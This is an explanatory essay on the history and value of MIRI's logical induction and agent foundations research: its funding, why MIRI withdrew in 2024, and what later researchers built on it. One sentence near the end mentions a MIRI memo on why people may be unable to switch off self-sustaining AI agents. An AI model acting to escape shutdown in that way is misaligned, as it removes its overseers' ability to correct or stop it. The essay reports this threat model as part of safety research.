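MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* describes the award as by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received, and credits the logical induction paper with improving Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI's technical output. The first lasting effect of logical induction on MIRI's finances was therefore positive, even though the algorithm was already publicly known to be too slow to use. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) had called the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)" on the day the paper was released, and nostalgebraist's criticisms were also public by the time of the grant.

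The next grant is weaker evidence of what funders thought of logical induction. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records $2,652,500 from Open Philanthropy over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The money was for general support, including alignment research, workshops, internships and a summer programme. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,703,750. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, had not withdrawn over the flaws of logical induction, so losing its funding cannot explain why MIRI had by then begun to move away from agent foundations.

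## Why MIRI withdrew from agent foundations

MIRI gave up two research programmes between 2020 and 2024, and accounts of its decline often treat them as one. The older programme, agent foundations, was the mathematical work that led to logical induction. The newer one began in 2017, depended on software engineering, and stayed almost entirely private. Soares meant the newer programme when he wrote in December 2020 that a project had "largely failed". MIRI kept its agent foundations team for another three and a half years.

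### A second programme beside the first

Within months of releasing the logical induction paper, MIRI's senior staff shortened their estimates of how long it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) cites AlphaGo as part of the evidence. In a few months, AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best, without any large conceptual advance. The estimates changed only moderately, and MIRI's researchers still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

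MIRI concluded that shorter timelines changed which lines of work were likely to produce results before AGI arrived, and that AGI was now more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day. Soares also forecast MIRI's 2017 progress in each research area on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The area that included logical uncertainty had scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, and he now expected a 2. The forecast took into account both the hours MIRI would spend on each area and the difficulty of the problems, so it doesn't show that he had lost faith in the subject.

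MIRI was still hiring for agent foundations in 2017. Its decision theorists were using logical inductors and trying to improve them. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the year's new research staff included Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, and agent foundations was among the topics of MIRI's workshops. Garrabrant took over the progress forecasts in March 2018, and MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) still includes logical uncertainty among the central problems.

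That November, Soares (2018) described the newer programme in *2018 Update*. Its researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and used abstract theory to reason about what they had built. They wanted new foundations for optimisation (the search for whatever best achieves a goal) that would be transparent from the start and could replace gradient descent. The programme appealed partly because it could move faster. Good engineers could contribute, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by finding a rare kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that "haste is essential". But embedded agency, the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, remained "a major focus".

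Soares also responded to the complaint that nobody used MIRI's theories. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, he wrote, and "they're not supposed to". The aim was deconfusion, and he was excited about having any theory of logical uncertainty at all, not about a particular algorithm or theorem in the paper. He added that readers who were unmoved by logical inductors would probably not care for the new programme either. So two years after the paper, MIRI accepted that logical induction had no practical use and did not consider this a flaw.

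In the update, MIRI also made most of its results private by default, partly because an idea about alignment might help people build dangerous AI. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which makes errors visible but does not speed anything up, so publishing a discovery of that kind is safe. Probability theory cannot classify a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had checked whether logical induction was dangerous before releasing it, although it involved "no practical engineering at all".

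### What failed in 2020

Two years later MIRI gave up on the newer programme as its main focus. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares explained that the project had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. They lost hope partly because of a sense of "moving too slowly", given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also cites less concrete progress than expected.

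MIRI reported on its other research separately and more warmly. It named Cartesian frames, by Garrabrant, and infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong about the world. Demski's highlights included an essay that drew a broader lesson about probability from logical induction.

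| | Agent foundations | Programme begun in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Definitions and theorems | Software, guided by abstract theory |
| Aim | Less confusion about reasoning and agency | The same, and a transparent alternative to gradient descent |
| Publication | Partly public | Almost entirely private |
| MIRI's view in December 2020 | Source of its most interesting public work that year | "Largely failed" |
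| End | The team left MIRI in June 2024 | MIRI scaled it back from December 2020 |

Soares had described the newer work as tackling the same problems as agent foundations from new angles, with the advantage that engineers could speed it up. When the newer work also proved too slow, MIRI had even less reason to expect agent foundations to finish in time.

### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. It supported the agent foundations team without trying to expand it. Its leaders were by then openly pessimistic about the whole field. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he did not consider any of the difficulties impossible for human science given 100 years and unlimited retries, but he thought people would have neither.

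That July, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares named Garrabrant and Kosoy as people working on the hard problems, which he thought most alignment researchers avoided. But he wrote that at the previous decade's rate of progress, such work would need "a century" to explain minds well enough to align them. He allowed that early breakthroughs might lead to faster ones, or that a group of fifty might succeed where three to six people had not.

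In 2023 MIRI shifted its focus to public outreach. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI thought they would. That October, MIRI described technical research as "no longer our top priority" in *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team* (2023).

MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 set three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people, communication with a broad audience, and research. The first two would probably take priority. Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications team, explained in April that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time" and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's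 research, disagreed with the decision. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that experience in agent foundations could help in setting safety standards.

A few months later, in its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with funds reserved for its own use, but decided against both.

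That August, Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. Dealing with the decision process, and later applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He did not report any mathematical objection to his work, and several people inside MIRI and others outside it had told him that he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

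### Did the critics persuade MIRI?

The order of events could suggest that MIRI withdrew from agent foundations because logical induction was impractical. Open Philanthropy's reviewers, nostalgebraist and Dewey had all published their criticisms by the end of 2017, and within a few years MIRI had other priorities. MIRI had added a research agenda closer to machine learning in 2016. *2017 Updates and Strategy* shows that it thought AGI was becoming more likely to resemble existing systems. In 2018, Soares agreed that practitioners had no use for logical induction.

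In its strategy statements of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2024, MIRI never gives LIA's running time as a reason for leaving agent foundations, and it never mentions that LIA's guarantees hold only in the limit. MIRI had acknowledged both drawbacks in 2016 and then hired more people for the work.

Two passages come close to giving distance from deep learning as a reason for the withdrawal. The first is the 2017 remark about AGI resembling present machine learning, which MIRI gave as a reason for somewhat different research priorities. In the second, from 2018, Soares observed that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. But he was discussing whether to publish MIRI's results, and did not propose giving up research that couldn't be applied this way.

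MIRI's next steps are stronger evidence than either passage. Someone convinced by Dewey would have moved towards neural networks, but MIRI tried to replace gradient descent. Soares thought that even major progress in making current systems robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". When the attempt to replace gradient descent also failed, MIRI still expected its next directions to look unlike those popular elsewhere. When the agent foundations team left in 2024, MIRI praised the researchers for making a real attempt at one of the most crucial problems people face.

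Years of hearing the same objections may have lowered the confidence of MIRI's leaders, even if they never said so. MIRI kept much of its thinking private, so this can't be ruled out, but the public documents don't directly support it.

### Did money and staff go elsewhere?

MIRI moved its people and money to other work. After 2017 a newer programme became its largest focus, and from 2023 it built up teams for communications and technical research on AI governance. Stewart reported that MIRI planned to expand the governance team from two people to between five and eight by the end of 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored agent foundations, also shifted their attention away from it.

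A shortage of money does not explain the closure. MIRI's spending rose from $1.75 million in 2016 to more than $7.4 million in 2020. It received about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and then held no formal fundraiser until 2025. Six months after the team left, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

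A small team would not have strained this budget. A commenter under Demski's post put a full alignment researcher's salary at $10,000 a month. Six researchers at that rate would cost $720,000 a year, about an eighth of the $5.6 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2024. Overheads would raise the cost, but the team would have had its own funds under the arrangement that MIRI considered and rejected.

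The change of strategy also made MIRI's income less certain, because MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had supported alignment research in 2019 would pay for policy work. An organisation short of funds would have had little reason to take that risk. MIRI shifted its resources because of a judgement about which work could still help.

### Did MIRI run out of time?

The reason MIRI gave most often was that progress was too slow. Soares said this of the newer programme in 2020 and of research like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's in 2022, and MIRI repeated it in 2024 when it closed the agent foundations team. That December, MIRI wrote that alignment research, both its own and the rest of the field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This statement covers two decades of technical work without separating the two programmes, which may be one reason people conflate them. It does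 include agent foundations, though, and MIRI named the team directly in its June 2024 newsletter.

In 2017 MIRI also expected AGI sooner than before, but it responded by adding a research programme rather than closing one. By the time it withdrew from agent foundations, the newer programme had failed, forecasts of AGI had grown shorter, and governments had begun to look more open to a halt in AI development than MIRI had thought possible.

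A commenter under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) argued that a halt to AI development is useful because people can do something with the extra time. The commenter asked why, if MIRI hoped to win that time, it would not at least give a legal home to research on problems that people would have to solve during the halt. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. But its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to go on supporting it themselves, though Bensinger considered such research a net benefit.

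That reply shows that lack of time was not the only reason, since the prospect of a long halt should otherwise have revived the case for slow theoretical work. Another reason may be that, by January 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not be attempting technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted people to use a halt to enhance human intelligence first, and to leave alignment to the more capable researchers who resulted. On that view, more time does not make today's team a good investment, although the commenter thought that those future researchers would still benefit from earlier work.

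Of the three explanations, the best supported by far is that MIRI judged progress to be too slow. MIRI moved money and staff in response to that judgement. The idea that critics influenced the decision remains a guess.

### Where the objections meet MIRI's reasons

MIRI's reasons for withdrawing concern how long further work would take. The objections to logical induction are about what people can do with the theory now, but they bear on MIRI's reasons because every missing piece of a theory adds years. Logical induction still needed a faster version, useful guarantees about early prices and a link to real AI systems, and it covered only one of the topics in HRAD. These gaps are not fatal if there is enough time to fill them.

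In chess, MIRI's own example, a computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. If logical induction took as long to go from an ideal to an outstanding practical system, that system would arrive in 2063. Most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or about 2032. Anyone who accepted that forecast could therefore decide to withdraw from agent foundations, whether they thought logical induction was impractical or promising.

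Soares's estimate of a century leads to the same conclusion, but it depends on the size of the team. Three to six people working for 100 years would put in 300 to 600 person-years. If the work divided perfectly, fifty people could do it in 6 to 12 years, which is close to the time MIRI's researchers thought they had. Soares had already explained in 2018 that the work might not divide so well, because he thought some confusions could not be cleared up until others had been, so extra researchers would have to wait for the earlier steps. Still, MIRI had not tried to enlarge the team in the years before it judged the progress too slow.

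Secrecy may have slowed the work too. In 2018 Soares expected that keeping results private would speed up research significantly, because researchers would think more freely and spend less time on explanation. Demski's impression was that it slowed research significantly, because private research lacks the feedback that public research gets. He also found it hard to see how secret results could do any good. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. Of the insiders' accounts of the closure, this comes closest to the critics' complaint, but Demski was criticising how MIRI worked, and he intended to carry on with agent foundations.

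The past decade's rate of progress may also be a poor guide if AI systems can do part of the research. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the field should be ready for a period when AI speeds up such work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that more plausible than it was in 2022. But Alpöge and Claude knew exactly what they had to prove, while much of agent foundations consists of finding the right definitions, and a proof checker can't verify that a definition of agency is the right one.

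### MIRI's position in late 2026

MIRI has not returned to agent foundations as a priority. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), published in December, described technical research as MIRI's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 and raising the alarm as its focus since. Soares and Yudkowsky had published a book for general readers that year, and MIRI planned to hire more people and try a range of experiments to warn others about superintelligence (MIRI, 2025). In June 2026, *Announcing* (2026) gave MIRI's aim as informing policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt.

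MIRI's research now serves that aim. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two other members of MIRI's governance team propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. People would remain free to use existing safe applications.

At the start of December 2026, none of the six newest posts on MIRI's website was about the mathematics of reasoning. They included a memo on why people may be unable to switch off AI agents that can support themselves, and another on China's willingness to negotiate.

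MIRI could now pay for such work. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, a little over half its target but more than any previous MIRI fundraiser. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), these gifts together roughly tripled its reserves.

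## Whether the investment paid off

People who disagree about whether logical induction was worth the money often mean different things by success. Dewey looked for theories that engineers could apply to real AI systems. Soares wanted to be less confused about reasoning, and a theory can help with that even if nobody implements it. Research can also succeed by giving later theorists something to build on, or by training people who go on to work elsewhere. A donor might ask only whether funding the work was a reasonable bet at the time, even if it failed.

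### Use in real systems

No leading AI developer has announced a use for logical induction. The closest thing to a practical descendant is *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), in which an independent researcher tested and trained small language models by betting against their answers. The traders placing these bets are limited by the number of statements in a bet, rather than by computing time as in logical induction. A two-statement trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on one question asked in two formats. A three-statement trader can also check steps such as "A, and A implies B, so B". For any fixed number of statements, a computer can find the most profitable bet efficiently, but nobody expects an efficient method for checking that a whole set of beliefs is consistent.

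Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary training can leave contradictions in a model however much text it learns from. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert φ and half deny it, and that those who assert it write formally 70 per cent of the time, while those who deny it write formally 30 per cent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give φ a probability of 70 per cent when asked formally and 30 per cent when asked casually. A trader can sell a share at 70 cents, buy one at 30 and keep 40 cents whether or not φ is true. The model correctly predicts which group is likely to be writing, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about φ.

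In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, traders could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Dragonevskiy then penalised a model during training for the traders' profits. This cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model's answers became uninformative. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy on other tasks. The largest model looked consistent partly because it was almost certain of most of its answers. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0 or 100 per cent can be consistent about negations and still be wrong about the facts, and Dragonevskiy says the method does not address factual errors.

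This is a real use of a trader with limited powers, but logical induction deserves only part of the credit. Dragonevskiy starts from the much older Dutch book argument, names logical induction as one of two inspirations for limiting the trader, and uses none of the 2016 theorems. The trained models aren't logical inductors either, because their answers stop changing when training ends. One researcher who had studied the theory had an intuition that practical systems would come "close enough" to the criterion for many of its results to carry over. But being close doesn't guarantee this, since even rounding prices to the nearest cent breaks the criterion.

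Logical induction has so far failed as a tool. MIRI never intended it as one, so only people who share Dewey's standard can conclude from this alone that the investment did not pay off.

### Clearer ideas

Logical induction answered the question of whether one computable reasoner could have so many good properties at once, and some theorists outside MIRI rate the answer highly. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty, is about prediction markets for claims that nothing will ever settle. Ordinary betting fails for such claims because no bet pays out. LIA handles this difficulty by checking that a trader can afford its bets in every plausible world, so the paper considers whether the method would transfer to claims outside formal logic, such as claims about events.

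The problem also comes up in game theory. *Math for AI safety* discusses FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate too. A practical FairBot has to limit its search. If it checks only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols and the shortest proof has 1,001, it defects against a reliable partner. An agent that could assign probabilities to unproved statements wouldn't need such a sharp cutoff, and the survey offers logical induction as one account of how it might assign them. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell have since collected open problems about programs of this kind.

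It is harder to establish whether ideas like these help anyone understand real agents. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) compares the field to the early theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computation is in 1936 by thinking about it, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair considers agency similar to computation because it does not depend on what an agent is made of. Powerful artificial agents do not exist yet, so Altair reads mathematics and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment.

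An outside critic replied that people remember the abstract theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition. The critic also thought experiments were possible, since people and current AI models both behave like agents in some ways, and saw little reason to trust what a theory implies about future machines if it can't describe either of them. Another commenter answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that information theory and much of relativity began with reasoning from first principles.

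Turing's definition of computation had support that logical induction lacks. Alonzo Church had defined computation in a completely different way, and the two definitions picked out exactly the same functions, which is a strong reason to think they had found the right concept. No independent definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty has turned out to match the logical induction criterion. Demski's unpublished theorem linking a weaker criterion to the original is a small step in that direction, but the weaker criterion is a variant of the same idea, so the link is less convincing than the agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions.

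### Later theory

Papers that cite logical induction vary widely in how much they depend on it. Kosoy's forecaster and the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues designed both use logical induction's idea of competitors with limited wealth, but each needed new theorems.

Other papers mention logical induction mainly for contrast. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* notes that logical induction resembles ARC's own work, but that a logical inductor learns from track records, which ARC's estimators are not meant to do. A citation count would not distinguish this paper from Kosoy's.

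Agent foundations has also influenced theorists through other results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is about agents that predict a world they are part of. Such an agent has to consider universes containing other agents that use the same predictor, so the predictor's definition refers to itself. The paper proves that a consistent solution exists. For comparison, it cites reflective oracles, described by Benja Fallenstein and others in 2015, which solve a similar problem. The paper's approach is related to MIRI's work on self-reference but doesn't use logical induction.

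Logical induction has been a modest success as a base for later theory. Other researchers have reused its central idea more than its theorems, and some of its most direct successors came from people who had worked with MIRI.

### Where the people went

Demski had no new funding when the agent foundations team left MIRI. In August 2024 he set up a Patreon page, where readers could pay him directly, although he did not expect it to become his main income. His main project is tiling agents, the study of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties its makers care about. He also describes it more broadly as asking when one intelligence can trust another. The answer might show when an AI system would want its successor to stay safe, and when people could justifiably trust an AI system. MIRI had set out this problem of self-trust ten years earlier. Demski planned to hold more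 of his research discussions in public.

Agent foundations now has several meetings and training courses that do not depend on MIRI. Iliad, an organisation for mathematical work on alignment, announced a five-day conference called Agent Foundations 2026 for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March. It was the third in a series, and logical induction was one of six listed topics. Iliad also planned a larger conference in Berkeley in August, which had 150 to 200 free places and included agent foundations among its subjects. It offered a month-long introduction to technical alignment in London three times in 2026 and paid for participants' travel and housing. Altair and Alfred Harwood run a research fellowship called Dovetail, where one fellow has been extending earlier results about which agents must contain a model of the world.

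New and growing organisations work on related problems:

- Dellago announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies AIXI, the idealised agent whose practical value Dewey had doubted. It plans to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous and to build prototypes of safeguards.
- ARC has a new executive director, who wrote in *Returning to ARC* that it would probably grow rapidly within a few months. Its aim is to explain how neural networks work and use the explanations to detect misalignment.
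- In the 2026 discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one participant recommended that mathematicians look at Kosoy's research agenda, a new group called Resolution, and the mathematical work of ARIA, a British government research agency.

In 2022 Soares counted three to six people doing the kind of work he thought necessary. A conference for 35 people therefore suggests growth, though some attendees may be students or work mainly on something else. Most of this activity isn't about logical induction, and some of it would exist even if MIRI had never hired anyone. MIRI's clearest contribution is the problems these groups still discuss.

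The field also has to compete for mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups that apply AI to mathematics. The post that began *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* complains that leading researchers are joining OpenAI without having thought about extinction risk for five minutes. Recruiting them to agent foundations would be difficult. A commenter there considered many of the field's problems either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. One ill-defined problem is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. There is no situation in which the statement is true, so someone has to decide what properties the answer should have before a mathematician can start work.

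### What the participants now think

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper and left MIRI in 2017, called the agent foundations agenda "unambiguously a failed project" after the team closed in 2024. She counted logical induction as progress, but wrote that the researchers had not come close to completing the theory of rationality they wanted. In about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive, she already expected its technical research to fail. She left open whether the starting ideas were wrong or whether hiring a few people with strong mathematical ability was the wrong way to complete them.

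Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is just as pessimistic, but about the whole field of alignment. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that tripling all the alignment research of the past two decades "still doesn't even come close to solving alignment". Benson-Tilsen doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, and suggested research on increasing human intelligence instead. ARCHES, Critch's 2020 survey, asked for estimates of how much computation is needed, which logical induction lacked. Soares had said in 2018 that he was excited to have any theory of logical uncertainty at all.

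A MIRI employee took a much more favourable view in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, after a potential donor asked how MIRI could tell that a project had achieved its goals and that the goals were valuable. Speaking personally and not for MIRI, the employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", and wrote that it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee thought MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee gave evidence of the agent foundations team's influence, but didn't say how valuable that influence was for safety.

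Taylor and the employee disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Taylor judges the agenda by whether it produced the theory it promised, which it didn't, while the employee judges the team by how much other people used its ideas. A programme can do well by the employee's standard without making AI any safer.

Another early contributor to agent foundations, who produced a result on cooperation between programs that later researchers built on, doubted in 2026 that the field had much connection to the AI systems now under development. This contributor called it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserved funding.

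Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, but took it up around the time MIRI gave it up. In a 2026 retrospective, he wrote that it was the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at deep scientific progress, and so the only part he would promote without reservation. He acknowledged that he could seem to be advertising his own work. A commenter objected that intelligence may be too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same of motion before Newton, or of life before Darwin.

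### A bet with unusual assumptions

A research programme can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in August 2017 that funders should cover the range of reasonable assumptions about how AI will develop. MIRI's work was controversial, she wrote, but it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Owen Cotton-Barratt had reasoned similarly when he donated to MIRI in late 2016. Work closer to mainstream AI was growing quickly and needed people more than money, while MIRI had missed a fundraising target. He estimated that these conditions raised the value of donating to MIRI, relative to other technical safety work, by a factor of 5 to 20.

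Here is how the argument works with invented numbers. Ten teams work on methods that can succeed only if advanced AI resembles today's neural networks, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it will. If it does, the ten teams together have a 90 per cent chance of success. An eleventh team would raise this to 91 per cent, adding 0.6 percentage points to the overall chance of success. The same money could instead go to HRAD. Dewey gave about 10 per cent odds that a mature HRAD would significantly help, given the other research people would do. If significant help counts as success, HRAD adds 10 percentage points multiplied by the chance that the money brings it to maturity. This is more than the eleventh team adds if that chance is above 6 per cent.

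So the portfolio argument can justify work with low odds of success, but only if the odds aren't too low. Soares estimated that such research would take a century at its past rate, which makes 6 per cent look optimistic for a team of three to six.

A donor also needs to know what success would be worth. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 add up to about $14.6 million. If C is the cost, m is the chance that the money brings the theory to maturity and h is the chance that a mature theory helps, the bet breaks even when

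value of success = C × (benefit per dollar elsewhere) / (m × h).

With Dewey's 10 per cent for h, the result depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Chance that the money brings the theory to maturity | Value needed if $1 elsewhere does $1 of good | Value needed if $1 elsewhere does $10 of good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about $290 million | about $2.9 billion |
| 10% | about $1.5 billion | about $15 billion |
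| 1% | about $15 billion | about $150 billion |

If preventing human extinction is valued at trillions of dollars, MIRI passes the threshold in every row. But at that valuation, a dollar spent on other safety research may also do far more than $10 of good, which would raise the threshold. The $14.6 million is only a rough measure of the cost, because it also paid for MIRI's other programmes and leaves out money from other donors. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year in total from 2019 to 2024.

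Dewey's figure is therefore not enough to judge whether the investment was good. Dewey thought in 2017 that MIRI's size was "approximately right". Ngo argues that MIRI had understood the dangers of AI so early that a funder willing to take risks "would then have funded them to excess".

Much of this disagreement is about the alternatives to funding MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI. Ngo blames researchers who worked on alignment at AI companies for speeding up the development of more capable systems. If he is right, some of the alternatives did harm, and MIRI's work looks good partly because it could not have the same effect. One commenter replied that the researchers who worked with neural networks had turned out to be right. Another pointed out that making AI more capable was much easier than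 aligning it, so it wasn't clear that any available strategy would have gone better.

Success might not have been entirely good either. Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory, objected that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more money in 2016 would have paid for this. When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited a plan from about 2013, which MIRI had not clearly retracted, and a later account from Taylor. Ngo thought the plan at least failed harmlessly, because its first step was to work out the theory.

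### Whether AI can finish the theory

AI systems that prove hard theorems could raise the chance that a theory like HRAD matures. One researcher argued in 2026 that AI would be close to superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, well before it could automate AI research. For a while, people could then prove things about AI systems faster than the systems improved. This might help safety more than capabilities, because developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but a dangerous system has to be safe the first time.

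Others in the same discussion doubted that the field needed more proofs. One wrote that there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the risks of advanced AI. The difficult part is turning a vague question about minds into a precise one. Another pointed out that the same theories might help people train more capable systems.

Logical induction is in a better position than most of agent foundations here, because it has a precise definition. Garrabrant's 2016 question about whether a logical inductor can trust its own final prices is precise enough to give to an AI system today. Measuring the trade-off between computing time and learning speed, which the 2016 paper left to others, would first require agreement on how to measure learning speed. Neither answer would show how to apply the theory to a neural network.

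People have also started to use AI for the less precise work. While Lionel Levine worked on *Math for AI safety*, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, organised into eight research agendas. Levine has released them for other mathematicians to work on. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project Ngo supervised, models a person whose present and future selves work against each other. AI helped substantially with the mathematics.

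Reports on how well AI systems invent new concepts were discouraging for much of the year. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) describes 50 open problems, chosen by the research group Epoch AI, that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. By August AI had solved three, and according to Epoch it used known techniques and no new theory. But the same report describes ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI announced, including new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, so three out of 50 understates what AI could already prove.

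The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A researcher who works with David Lorell on such theory said they tried to give tasks to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts, and sometimes combined a few of them into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. Someone later asked whether the newer models Fable and Sol were different. The reply was that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was still unclear whether they were better at new theory.
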